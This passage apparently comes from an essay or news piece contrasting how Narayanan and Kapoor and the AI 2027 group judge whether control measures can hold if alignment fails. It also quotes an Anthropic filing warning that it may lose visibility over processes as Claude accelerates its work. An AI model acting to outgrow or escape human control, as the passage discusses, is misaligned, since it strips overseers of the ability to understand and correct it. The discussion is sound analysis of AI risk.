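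The agreement may not last as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other forms of control to help even if alignment falls short, while the AI 2027 group expects those controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people. The two groups could fund the same alignment research and, if it failed, disagree about whether to use a powerful system.

The rule against handing technology companies over to AI may come under pressure first. In its November filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic warns that as Claude accelerates its work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", and that these processes could become difficult for any human to understand and control.
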